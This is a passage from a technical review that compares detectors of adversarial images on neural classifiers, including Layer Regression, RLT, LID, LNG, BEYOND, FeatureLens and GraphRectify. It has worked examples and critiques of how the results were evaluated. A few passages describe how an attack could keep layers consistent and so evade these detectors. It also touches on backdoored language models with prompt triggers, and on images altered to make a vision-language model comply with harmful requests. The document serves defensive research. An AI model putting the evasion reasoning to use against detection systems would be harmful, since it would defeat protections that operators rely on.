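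| ResNet50 | 5, 8, 13 of 15 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| InceptionV3 | 15, 25, 35 of 94 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| ViT | 8, 13, 17 of 23 | 0.990 | 0.952 |
| DeiT | 8, 13, 17 of 24 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| LeViT | 3, 5, 7 of 12 | 0.981 | 0.970 |

The lowest result was 0.846, for ANDA against ViT on CIFAR-100. The results are impressively consistent, given that the classifiers include both convolutional networks and transformers.

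The lead over the other methods is less impressive. The runner-up, VLAD, compares the classifier's output with that of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. VLAD's average AUC was 0.893 on ImageNet and 0.765 on CIFAR-100. Five of the other six methods were designed to clean images rather than detect attacks. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by checking whether cleaning changed the label. This test gives only two possible scores, so its AUC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. If cleaning changes the label of 30% of attacked images and 4% of clean ones, the AUC is 0.63.

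The sixth was feature squeezing, whose AUC fell as low as 0.005 on VGG19 with CIFAR-100. In nearly every pair, squeezing changed the output less for the attacked image than for the clean one, as one would expect if the attacks pushed images so far into the wrong class that squeezing couldn't bring them back. A detector that flagged low scores instead of high ones would have had an AUC of 0.995.

In the 2025 version, Layer Regression averaged 0.98, and the next best method averaged 0.64. The gap is larger mainly because Mumcu and Yilmaz moved VLAD from the main comparison to a smaller test of 1,000 images and three classifiers, where it averaged 0.88. That test also included EPS-AD, a stronger method that repeatedly perturbs the image with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) and averages the effects. EPS-AD and Layer Regression both averaged 0.99, and EPS-AD was slightly ahead on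 ResNet50.

Layer Regression's advantage over EPS-AD is therefore speed. It took 0.0004 seconds per image, while EPS-AD took 3 seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that Layer Regression is 1.3 million times faster, but these timings make it about 7,500 times faster.

The seven attacks don't include any that search for the smallest change that fools the network, such as DeepFool and CW. Attacks of that kind may produce a smaller gap in the last hidden layer, and Layer Regression needs a large one. Its AUCs were somewhat lower on L2 versions of PGD and APGD (0.95 to 0.96) than on targeted L-infinity versions (0.98 to 0.99). But it also did well on traffic signs attacked with patches (0.95) or projected natural light (0.94), even though such attacks needn't keep the change to the image small.

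### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues predict in the opposite direction. In the example of the cat classified as a dog, the last hidden layer looks like a dog's, so a network trained on clean images should reconstruct the earlier activations of a dog. The actual ones still look like a cat's. Yun and colleagues call this Recovery Testing (RT). They train a separate network of three or four layers, Rₖ, for each hidden layer k that they want to check. The squared error at that layer is:

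eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

Here zₖ(x) is the representation at layer k, and z_L(x) is the representation at the last hidden layer.

RT scores both the size of these errors and how concentrated they are in a few layers, following the assumption that attacks cause a few large shifts. It first converts the errors into shares that add up to 1, using softmax, and then computes the entropy of the shares:

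pₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

H = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

With N layers to check, the entropy is ln N if the errors are all equal, and close to 0 if one layer has nearly the whole share. The score is:

RT(x) = (ln N − H) × ln(average of the errors)

The first factor is the concentration and the second the size. Here are two sets of four errors with the same average:

| | Even errors | Peaked errors |
|---|---|---|
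| Errors | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6.5 |
| Shares | 0.25 each | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.993 |
| Entropy H | 1.386 | 0.052 |
| Concentration, ln 4 − H | 0 | 1.335 |
| Size, ln 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| RT | 0 | 0.925 |

Yun and colleagues found that clean images produced fairly even errors on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, while several attacks produced one or a few much larger errors.

Because the score multiplies the two factors, four errors of 100 each also score 0, since they are even. An attack could therefore make every reconstruction much worse without raising the score. The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing the peaked errors by 25 gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.26, which keeps their proportions but lowers the concentration from 1.335 to 0.006, because softmax depends on the differences between errors, not their ratios. If the average error is below 1, its logarithm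 is negative, so more concentrated errors get a lower score.

Concentration mattered much less than size. Yun and colleagues removed each factor in turn and tested RT on FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and Square Attack. The average AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.954 without concentration and to 0.864 without size. A detector that used only the average error would close the loophole for even errors and lose very little in this test. RT's success is also weak evidence for its underlying assumption, because large reconstruction errors would reveal most of the attacks whether or not a few layers caused them.

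Transformers need more preparation because each layer's output is large. For a ViT with 12 blocks, Yun and colleagues used the last block's output to reconstruct the outputs of the initial patch layer and the 11 earlier blocks. They split each earlier block's output into six chunks and the patch layer's into 14 strips, then trained 80 networks, one for each piece.

### Testing the logits

RT can't check the logits, because there is no later layer to reconstruct them from. Yun and colleagues therefore add Logit-layer Testing (LT), which transforms the image slightly and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers. Like the detectors that use flips or smoothing, LT needs an altered copy of the image, but it learns the transformation from clean images.

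Each transformation is a matrix, W, that initially leaves the image unchanged. Training adjusts W to minimise the LT scores of clean images. This favours transformations that change the hidden activations a lot while leaving the output stable.

For each transformation, LT measures two changes:

Δz = average over the chosen layers of ‖zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(Wx)‖²

Δℓ = ‖o − p(Wx)‖²

Here p(Wx) is the list of class probabilities for the transformed copy, and o is a list with a 1 for the class that the network gave the original image and 0 for every other class. If the label changes, Δℓ is at least 0.5. The score combines these changes with the entropy of the original output, H(p(x)), which is high when the network is unsure:

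LT(x) = average over W of [ln(H(p(x)) × Δℓ + ε) − ln(Δz + ε)]

In this formula, ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, and has nothing to do with the attacker's limit.

Suppose Δz is 4 in each of these cases:

| Image | Output for the image | Output for the copy | H | Δℓ | LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | Cat 95%, dog 5% | Cat 93%, dog 7% | 0.199 | 0.010 | −7.6 |
| Attacked cat | Dog 90%, cat 10% | Cat 70%, dog 30% | 0.325 | 0.980 | −2.5 |
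| Attacked cat, high confidence | Dog 99.99%, cat 0.01% | Cat 70%, dog 30% | 0.001 | 0.980 | −8.3 |

The first attack raises the score, as intended. The second changes the label but lowers the score below the clean image's, because the network is almost certain of the wrong class and the entropy cancels the effect of the label change.

Without the entropy, LT's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.594 on PGD and from 0.996 to 0.571 on AutoAttack, so the ratio of output change to feature change alone was hardly better than chance on these attacks. PGD often leaves the network very confident, and this unusual confidence may be what makes the images detectable. On CW, the AUC rose from 0.971 to 0.993 when Yun and colleagues removed the change in the hidden layers from the formula, so the terms evidently detect different attacks.

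Learning several transformations made little difference. One matrix gave almost the same AUC as four.

### Adding the two scores

RT and LT have different scales, so adding them directly would let one dominate. Yun and colleagues compare each score with the scores of a set of clean images to find its percentile, F. They then look up the value at the same percentile of the standard bell curve. A score at the clean median becomes 0, one at the 84th percentile becomes about 1, and one at the 97.7th becomes about 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this look-up, the combined score is:

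RLT(x) = [Φ⁻¹(F_RT(x))]² + [Φ⁻¹(F_LT(x))]²

An image at the 97.7th percentile for RT and the 84th for LT scores 2² + 1² = 5. The average for clean images is about 2.

Squaring makes an unusually low score count against an image as much as an unusually high one. An LT score at the 2.3rd percentile becomes −2 and adds 4 to the total, the same amount as a score at the 97.7th percentile. RLT could therefore catch the very confident attack in the table above, if few clean images score as low. But it also penalises clean images whose layers agree unusually well.

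The percentiles also cap the score. Any result beyond the range of the clean images gets the same value, however extreme it is. With 5,000 clean images, that value is about 3.7, so neither test can add more than about 14 to RLT. This is usually enough to flag an image, because if RT and LT were independent, only 5% of clean images would have an RLT above about 6.

Combining the tests makes sense because they respond differently to attack strength. As Yun and colleagues raised the perturbation limit, RT generally improved, while LT often got worse. Starting both tests at the same layer lowered the average AUC by 0.008 to 0.013 compared with the best separate choices of starting layer. RLT therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of layers than Layer Regression was on DeiT.

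### Attacks that keep the layers consistent

Yun and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error at a layer must rise under a certain condition. The attack has to move the actual representation further than it moves the reconstruction, by more than twice the largest error on clean images. The same reasoning works if the reconstruction moves further than the actual representation, as with the cat whose early layers hardly change. In either case, the error is at least the difference between the two movements minus the clean error. With a clean error of 1:

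| What the attack does | Layer moves by | Reconstruction moves by | Error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes mainly the last layers | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Changes an earlier layer in a way the last one doesn't record | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Changes an earlier layer in a way the last one still records | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the third case, the reconstruction can closely match the actual representation, and the error may be no larger than for a clean image. The last layer then accurately summarizes the altered earlier layer, even though the label is wrong.

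The last layers may well keep information about an attacked image's original class, since Chen and colleagues trained a network that could often recover that class from the deep layers. If the last hidden layer still contains enough information about the cat, a reconstruction from it could produce a cat's early activations, and the method would miss the attack. Whether this happens with RT is less clear, because its networks learn only from clean images and may not recognise the traces an attack leaves.

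An attack can also change the early layers enough that the later layers' activations are consistent with them. For example, if it gave the first checked layer exactly the activations produced by a real photo of a dog, every later layer would respond as it does to that photo, and neither Layer Regression nor RT would find an inconsistency between the checked layers. This should be harder the closer the first checked layer is to the image, since the attacker can change the pixels only slightly. However, the DeiT test showed that early layers predict late ones poorly, so a developer can't simply move every check to the start of the network.

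When the layers agree, LT can still detect some adversarial images, because the label may change when LT transforms the image. But if the image is far enough inside the wrong class, the output stays stable too, and RLT has to rely on another anomaly, such as the network's unusually high confidence.

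## How the detectors compare on the same attacks

Yun and colleagues compared their tests, RT, LT and RLT, with older detectors that also look for features that don't fit together. Most of these detectors compare an image's representation with those of stored images. Others compare the classifier's output with a second network's.

### What the rivals look for

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a method from 2018, looks at how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it in a layer. If the neighbours lie along a line, doubling the search distance roughly doubles their number. If they fill a plane, it quadruples it. LID estimates the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

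LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector computes LID at each layer from an image's distances to its nearest neighbors, then trains a classifier on the values from clean and attacked images. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Adversarial images should have higher values, on the theory that an attack pushes them out of the narrow region where clean images lie.

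The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a representation is from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much each activation normally varies:

d(x) = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the representation, μ_c is the average representation for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.01. A deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second adds 25.

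Lee and colleagues applied this idea to adversarial images in 2018, using one covariance matrix for all classes. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate matrix for each class, leaving out unreliable data. They compress the representations first because the matrix grows quickly with the number of activations. A layer with 512 activations needs 131,328 different entries. Either version could miss an attack that moves a cat image's activations close to the average for dogs, because the score depends only on the nearest class.

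Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) finds the training images whose representations are most similar to the input's at each layer and checks their labels. If an attack makes the network classify a cat as a dog, the neighbours may be mostly cats in the early layers and mostly dogs in the late ones. DkNN treats an image as more suspicious when its neighbours' labels disagree with the network's label more than they usually do for clean images.

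The latent neighbourhood graph (LNG) also starts from stored images, both clean and adversarial. It links the new image to stored images with similar representations, and a graph neural network then classifies the new image from the resulting graph.

The sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) adds a second classifier, trained on transformed images, whose class boundaries lie in slightly different places. The two classifiers usually give similar outputs for a clean image, but their outputs may differ for an adversarial image close to a boundary. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, learns to tell them apart by comparing these outputs.

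BEYOND makes many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It runs them through an external self-supervised network, which has learned from unlabelled pictures to give altered copies of a picture similar representations. BEYOND then checks whether the copies' labels match the classifier's label for the image, and whether their representations resemble the image's. An attack designed for the classifier may not fool the external network, so that network's output can differ from the classifier's.

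### Results on CIFAR-10

Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-110 and L-infinity limits of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD. LID and LNG train on attacked images, so they have separate results for attacks they had seen in training and attacks they hadn't. The unseen results leave out CW, which was therefore probably the training attack. BEYOND, RT, LT and RLT train on no attacks, so every attack is unseen for them. The table gives the AUC:

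| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.595 |
| LID, unseen attacks | 0.711 | 0.613 | 0.662 |
| LID, seen attacks | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.859 |
| LNG, unseen attacks | 0.985 | 0.631 | 0.947 |
| LNG, seen attacks | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.988 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| RT | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.854 |
| LT | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| RLT | 0.999 | at least 0.986 | 0.960 |

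RLT came first or second on PGD, so its AUC there can't be lower than LT's.

The detectors that need no attacked images did best overall. LNG did nearly as well on attacks in its training data, but its AUC on PGD fell from 0.914 to 0.631 when PGD was left out. On AutoAttack, it fell from 0.840 to 0.585. RT and RLT both had an AUC of almost 1 on AutoAttack, and BEYOND had 0.992.

DkNN was close to chance on PGD, possibly because PGD pushes images so far into the wrong class that their neighbours in the late layers have the wrong label too. DkNN's results are the same for seen and unseen attacks, which suggests that it didn't learn from attacked images, even though Yun and colleagues list it among the methods that need them.

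BEYOND was the most consistent detector, with an AUC of at least 0.989 on every attack. Its AUC on Square Attack was 0.993, which means that a clean image scores higher than an adversarial one in 0.7% of pairs, compared with 4% for RLT. RLT did worse than LT alone on this attack because it combines LT with RT, which was much weaker.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the classifier was a DenseNet-121 and the limits for FGSM and PGD were the same:

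| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.892 | 0.780 | 0.689 |
| LID, unseen attacks | 0.903 | 0.526 | – |
| LID, seen attacks | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.588 |
| LNG, unseen attacks | 0.969 | 0.896 | – |
| LNG, seen attacks | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.861 |
| BEYOND | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| RT | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| LT | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| RLT | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.912 |

No detector was best against every attack. BEYOND did best on CW and RLT did best on PGD, but LNG and LID beat both on FGSM if they had trained on it. When the detectors had not trained on FGSM, RLT and BEYOND effectively tied, with AUCs of 0.9760 and 0.9759. Yun and colleagues count RLT as the winner, but each result varied between runs by more than the difference between the two.

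On CW, RLT did worse than either of the tests it combines. The squaring in its formula may be responsible, because it also raises the scores of clean images with unusually low results on RT or LT.

LID is the clearest example of how much the training attacks matter. Its AUC on PGD was 0.981 when it had trained on PGD and 0.526 when it hadn't, so it can look excellent or useless depending on which result a paper reports. On CW, its AUC was only 0.588 even when it had trained on CW.

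### What the detectors cost

RLT adds 2.59 million parameters (learned weights and constants) to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 1.49 times the classifier's own parameter count. LNG adds 4.81 times the classifier's count, and BEYOND adds 11.91 times.

The order is different for computation. LNG needs 0.286 billion arithmetic operations, RLT 0.491 billion and BEYOND 0.715 billion. Neither measure includes the memory for the stored images that LNG, LID and DkNN search for neighbours.

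BEYOND's disadvantage in size is partly due to the choice of classifier, a ResNet-110 with only about 1.7 million parameters. The same external model would be only 0.8 times the size of a classifier with 25 million parameters. RLT's networks would probably have to grow with the classifier, because they reconstruct its layers. But a larger classifier usually handles harder pictures, and BEYOND might then need a larger external model too. The external model must also suit the kind of picture being classified. A hospital that classifies retinal scans may not find a suitable one, but it can train RLT's networks on its own clean scans.

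### How far to trust the tables

The figures for the rival detectors come from Yun and colleagues, who developed RLT and so had more reason to tune it than the others. They used the same classifiers and attack limits as earlier papers, but they don't say in the main text which detectors they ran themselves and which results they copied. Only LNG's results lack a standard deviation over five runs, which suggests that Yun and colleagues copied at least those. A copied result may come from different attacked images, even if the attack has the same name and limit.

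Comparing results between papers is even riskier. RAID had an AUC of 1.00 on PGD and RT had 0.969, but the perturbation limit in RAID's test was 15 times as large. Within the tables above, the FGSM limit is 2.5 times the PGD limit, so a lower AUC on PGD doesn't show that PGD is harder to detect at equal strength.

Detection results also depend on the classifier. Under the same limit, DkNN's AUC on FGSM was 0.616 with the CIFAR-10 network and 0.892 with the ImageNet one. A ranking of detectors on one network may not hold for another. On PGD, for example, BEYOND did better than RT on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet.

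These tables omit two rival detectors. Yun and colleagues didn't include the Mahalanobis detector, and they tested SID only against adaptive attackers.

### Watching the loss instead of the activations

More recent detectors provide some outside evidence on how useful it is to read hidden layers. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, slightly alter the classifier's weights many times and record how the loss on each image changes, rather than comparing activations. They compute the loss for the class the original network chose, because the correct class is unknown.

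If the network recognises two cats by the same features, a change in the weights that affects one should affect the other, so their losses should rise and fall together. An attacked image may get the label "cat" for other reasons, and its loss should then follow a different pattern. The detector therefore correlates the losses of each new image with those of a trusted set of clean images. Here are some invented losses for three altered versions of a network:

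| Image | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Correlation with the trusted cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| New clean cat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Attacked dog labelled "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The real procedure takes 2,000 small steps through the space of possible weights. Each step adds random noise, but also pulls the weights back towards their original values and keeps the loss on clean images low. The detector discards the first 250 sets of weights and uses the remaining 1,750.

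On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for FGSM. These are lower than BEYOND's results on every attack, but the two tests used different networks, and Keenan and colleagues don't give the attack limits with their results. They ran no other detector on these attacked images, so their results can't be used to check the ranking above.

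The figures may also be higher than a working system could achieve. The detector scored all the test images together. It placed them on a map according to their correlations and measured each one's distance from its ten nearest trusted images. Attacked images that resemble each other can then form a cluster, which makes them easier to separate. A camera system that must judge each picture as it arrives doesn't have this advantage. In a separate test on backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone trains into a network and a trigger activates), scoring the images together worked better on average than scoring them one at a time.

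The theoretical argument for the method is also about backdoors. A backdoor must leave the network's performance on clean images intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it has to rely on weight changes that have little effect on how the network processes those images. Adversarial images exploit what the network learned in ordinary training and don't need such changes, so this argument doesn't explain why the method seems to work on them.

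The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor with 2,000 altered versions of the network, or roughly 0.015 seconds with 250. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little computation, then using theirs only to check the images it flags.

They did rerun a Mahalanobis detector, but on language models with backdoors. Its AUC was 0.943 when a fixed marker in the prompt triggered the backdoor, and 0.554 when the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 1.000 and 0.982 on the same two backdoors. The Mahalanobis detector's performance depends on the kind of anomaly, but these text results don't show how it ranks against other detectors on images.

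### Detection without any hidden layer

The detector in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the image to 51 numbers without using the classifier it protects. Nine describe how much of the image is coarse or fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a set of normal ones. A small classifier then learns from these numbers to separate clean images from attacked ones. The best version used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

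When the training and test attacks were the same, this version was at least 99.5% accurate on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues compared it with HSGL, which does use the hidden layers: it records which ReLU neurons are on or off and groups images with similar patterns. HSGL was 98.1% to 98.9% accurate on the same attacks, so the difference was small. It was much larger on unseen attacks:

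| Training attack | Test attack | FeatureLens: accuracy | AUC | HSGL: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CW | 91.6% | 0.998 | 82.4% | 0.811 |
| CW | PGD | 99.4% | 0.999 | 83.2% | 0.822 |
| CW | DAmageNet | 89.8% | 0.993 | 86.3% | 0.854 |

FeatureLens's AUC stayed above 0.99 even where its accuracy fell to about 90%. It still scored nearly all attacked images higher than clean ones, but the threshold it had learned from one attack was wrong for another.

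If simple statistics of the picture can reveal an attack, a high AUC for a detector that reads hidden layers doesn't prove that the activations contributed anything. RLT's AUC of 0.999 on FGSM, for example, could partly reflect visible grain in the images.

The results for CW are surprisingly good, given that the attack usually changes images very little. Image statistics would also differ if the clean and attacked pictures were resized or saved differently, so a test needs to treat both groups identically. Yang and colleagues also say they kept DAmageNet for testing only, yet they report results for detectors trained on it.

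Image statistics should work less well as attacks get weaker, and another of their tests supports this. They applied FeatureLens to pictures altered to make a vision-language model (one that reads both pictures and text) comply with harmful requests. Accuracy was 98.2% with no limit on the size of the change, but fell to 92.4% at a limit of 0.125 and 86.8% at 0.063. PGD's limit in the test of RLT was only 0.02, about a third of the smallest limit here. Hidden layers may well be more useful against such small changes, where the picture itself contains less evidence of an attack.

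### Classifiers trained on activations

None of these studies compares classifiers trained on activation differences with the other detectors on equal terms. Eniser and colleagues tested RAID against LSA, DSA and mMutant, but not against LID, LNG or BEYOND. Yun and colleagues tested the alarm model by Sperl and colleagues only against an adaptive attacker, so their tables don't give its AUC on ordinary attacks. Yang and colleagues tested HSGL, which uses activation patterns, but didn't test any of the detectors that did well in the tables above.

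Both LNG and RAID can do very well on attacks used in training and badly on others. But RAID transferred well from CW and DeepFool to stronger attacks, while LNG, probably trained on CW in that test, did poorly on PGD. The tests used different networks and very different limits, so they don't show that RAID would generalise better in a direct comparison.

A fair comparison would test every detector on the same classifier and the same successful attacks, with both small and large perturbation limits. Detectors that need attacked images for training would all train on the same attacks, and no detector's layers or settings would be chosen using the test results. The comparison would report TPR at a low FPR as well as AUC. It would also include a detector based on image statistics, such as FeatureLens, because only an improvement over that kind of detector can be credited to the hidden layers.

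## How many images the detectors need for training and for setting the alarm threshold

A developer may need images to build a reference, to train the detector and to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Clean images are usually easy to get, but attacked images take more work because someone has to run the attack on each picture. Developers also can't make examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet.

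### Why the form of the input matters

The more numbers a detector receives for each image, the more training images it usually needs. Goswami and colleagues' classifier receives 20 distances, one per layer, and RAID's forest receives 64 activations. Metzen and colleagues' detector receives all the feature maps of a layer, which for example amount to 16,384 activations in a layer with 64 filters at 16 by 16 positions.

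A linear classifier adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. With d inputs, it can almost always separate d + 1 images perfectly, even if their labels are random. That is 21 images for 20 distances and 16,385 images for 16,384 activations. A perfect score on 200 training images is therefore strong evidence that a classifier with 20 inputs can detect adversarial images, but no evidence that one with 16,384 inputs can.

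The number of training images a detector needs also depends on its design. Metzen and colleagues' detector is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position. A 3 by 3 filter that reads 64 feature maps has 576 weights, however large the maps are.

Choosing which neurons to read also takes data. RAID picks 64 neurons, from 320 on MNIST or 2,208 on CIFAR-10, by comparing their average activations. Even if none of the 2,208 reacted to the attack, about 22 would show a difference large enough to occur by chance only one time in 100. More images wouldn't lower that number, but they would make real differences easier to distinguish, because four times as many images halve the size of the chance differences.

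Eniser and colleagues trained RAID on up to 5,000 clean images and 5,000 attacked ones for each attack. They got this number by halving a test set, so it isn't an estimate of the fewest images RAID needs.

A detector with few inputs can still need many images. Goswami and colleagues averaged 40,000 photographs before measuring any distances. RLT needs no attacked images, but in a test of its threshold, Yun and colleagues used 40,000 clean images to train its networks and transformations, 5,000 to set its percentiles and up to 5,000 to set the threshold.

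RLT might need fewer training images. On CIFAR-100, reconstruction networks with 73,588 parameters in total had an AUC of 0.996 against PGD, compared with 0.998 for networks with 5.2 million. Smaller networks usually need less training data, but this test did not vary the amount of data.

### Training on a few hundred images

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how a detector improves as its training set grows. The detector takes feature maps from four stages of a classifier, reduces each map to one number, and converts each stage's numbers into a list of 128. A small graph neural network compares the four lists and outputs the probability that the image was attacked. The detector trains on clean images and PGD-attacked copies of them.

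In tests, a detector built for one classifier did not work on a replacement classifier without retraining. Its AUC averaged 0.30, which is worse than chance. To reuse the detector, GraphRectify keeps the trained graph network and retrains only the layers that convert the new classifier's activations into lists of numbers. It also runs each image through the old classifier. A small network then compares the two classifiers' lists and adjusts each number in the new classifier's list by at most 0.1.

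The table gives the AUC for detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier and for transferred ones. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Share of the training data | CIFAR-10: from scratch | Transferred | STL-10: from scratch | Transferred | SVHN: from scratch | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
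| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

The attacks in this test also tried to fool the detector, so these figures are not comparable with results against static attackers.

A detector trained from scratch on 420 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training data) and their attacked copies had an AUC of 0.867, not far below its best result of 0.916 with 4,200 images. A few hundred images can therefore be enough to train a moderately good detector. However, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used up to 512 further images to choose which version of the detector to keep. They also trained only on PGD, and all the test attacks had the same L-infinity limit of 0.031, so the results don't show whether a detector could learn to recognise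 DeepFool or the L2 version of CW from so few examples.

Detectors trained on fewer images also received fewer training updates. They trained on batches of 128 images, with at most 20 batches in each pass through the data, and made five passes on CIFAR-10. That gives about 20 updates with 420 images and 100 updates with 4,200. On STL-10, 1% is only about 90 images, which gives one update per pass and five in total. Some of the weakness at 1% may therefore come from stopping too early. The transferred detector did much better with 1% of SVHN, where it made 30 passes.

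The limit on batches may also explain why the results stop improving. A detector given all 42,000 CIFAR-10 training images went through no more updates than one given 4,200, and could train on at most 12,800 of the 42,000. The table doesn't show how much the detector would improve if it trained longer and used the rest.

Transferring a detector doesn't reliably make up for a lack of data. With 1% of the data, training from scratch had a higher average AUC than transfer (0.789 compared with 0.764). Transfer did better on average with 5% or more of the data, but on STL-10 it did better only with 25% or more. Transfer also requires running both classifiers on every image.

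### A perfect score that didn't last

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) tried to detect attacks on classifiers that judge whether a face is real or computer-generated. One of their detectors measured Mahalanobis distances at five layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and fed them to a logistic regression, a linear classifier. They trained it on 100 images from each of four groups: real faces, generated faces, real faces compressed as JPEGs, and attacked generated faces.

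The detector separated the attacked images from each of the other groups with an AUC of 1.000. Kim and colleagues then recalculated the reference using a competition's 24,404 test images as well, and applied the same logistic regression, which detected none of their 1,002 attacked images. None of the five repairs they tried raised detection above 4.4%.

The detector collapsed because the average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, so the boundary that the logistic regression had learned no longer fit. Bad luck in a small sample can't explain the collapse. Even a detector that misses 3% of attacks would catch 100 out of 100 only about 5% of the time, and this one went on to miss them all.

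Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater variety of the larger collection. But greater variety should make Mahalanobis distances smaller, because the formula divides by the variance.

The small size of the first sample may be a better explanation. Each of the detector's five inputs depended on hundreds of thousands of estimates. A layer with 1,024 activations, for example, has a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 100 images. Kim and colleagues used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, in which all activations vary equally and independently. This correction weakens as the sample grows, so the distances can change even if the images don't.

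In another test, Kim and colleagues used activation differences directly. They filtered each image in three ways and recorded how far the representation moved at one layer of a deepfake classifier, along with the change in the classifier's output. A logistic regression on these four numbers separated attacked images from JPEG-compressed ones with an AUC of 0.998, and from all unattacked images with an AUC of 0.932. The second figure is rather uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.064 across five splits of the data. They say this detector, too, needs refitting for each classifier and each new source of images.

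### One clean image for comparison

Some detectors are designed for cases where few reference images are available. The one that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, describe compares the input with a single clean image of the class that the network chose. It works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the input and randomly change up to three of its pixels.
2. Among stored clean images of the predicted class, find the one whose representation is closest to the input's.
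3. Apply one tiny FGSM step to the input, the copy and the stored image, and record the direction in which each representation moves.
4. Compare the three directions in pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other most probable classes, and give all the similarities to a random forest.

The idea is that an attack pushes similar images in similar directions. If the attack step moves a clean dog's representation by (2, 1) and the stored dog's by (4, 2), the two movements point the same way and their cosine is 1. If it moves the representation of an attacked cat labelled "dog" by (−1, 2), that movement is at right angles to the stored dog's, and the cosine is 0.

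Results stopped improving beyond four classes, which give the forest just 12 input features. The AUC averaged 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet over five attacks, including FGSM, PGD and CW.

The detector compares each input with one clean image, but it needs many more to choose from and to train on. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues chose that image from a store of 20,000 and used 10,000 others to make adversarial images and train the forest. On ImageNet, they stored 10,000 images and trained on 20,000. The ImageNet store had only about ten images per class, compared with about 2,000 on CIFAR-10, so the method may well work with few reference images per class, although the forest's training set was large in both cases.

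MetaAdvDet (2019) addresses the shortage of attacked images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe it as using meta-learning to adapt a detector to unseen attacks. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Here, each task would be to recognise one kind of attack. The developer still needs many examples of known attacks for this training, and a few examples of the new attack once somebody has noticed it.

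### Setting the threshold

The rule that Yun and colleagues use for calibration is to score n clean images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position k as the threshold:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. With 1,000 images and an α of 5%, k is 951, so the threshold is the 951st score.

For an FPR of 1%, the rule needs at least 99 clean images. With 99 images, k is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the threshold is the highest score. With 98, k is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99. There is no 99th score, so the detector would let every image through. An FPR of 5% needs at least 19 images, and 0.1% needs at least 999.

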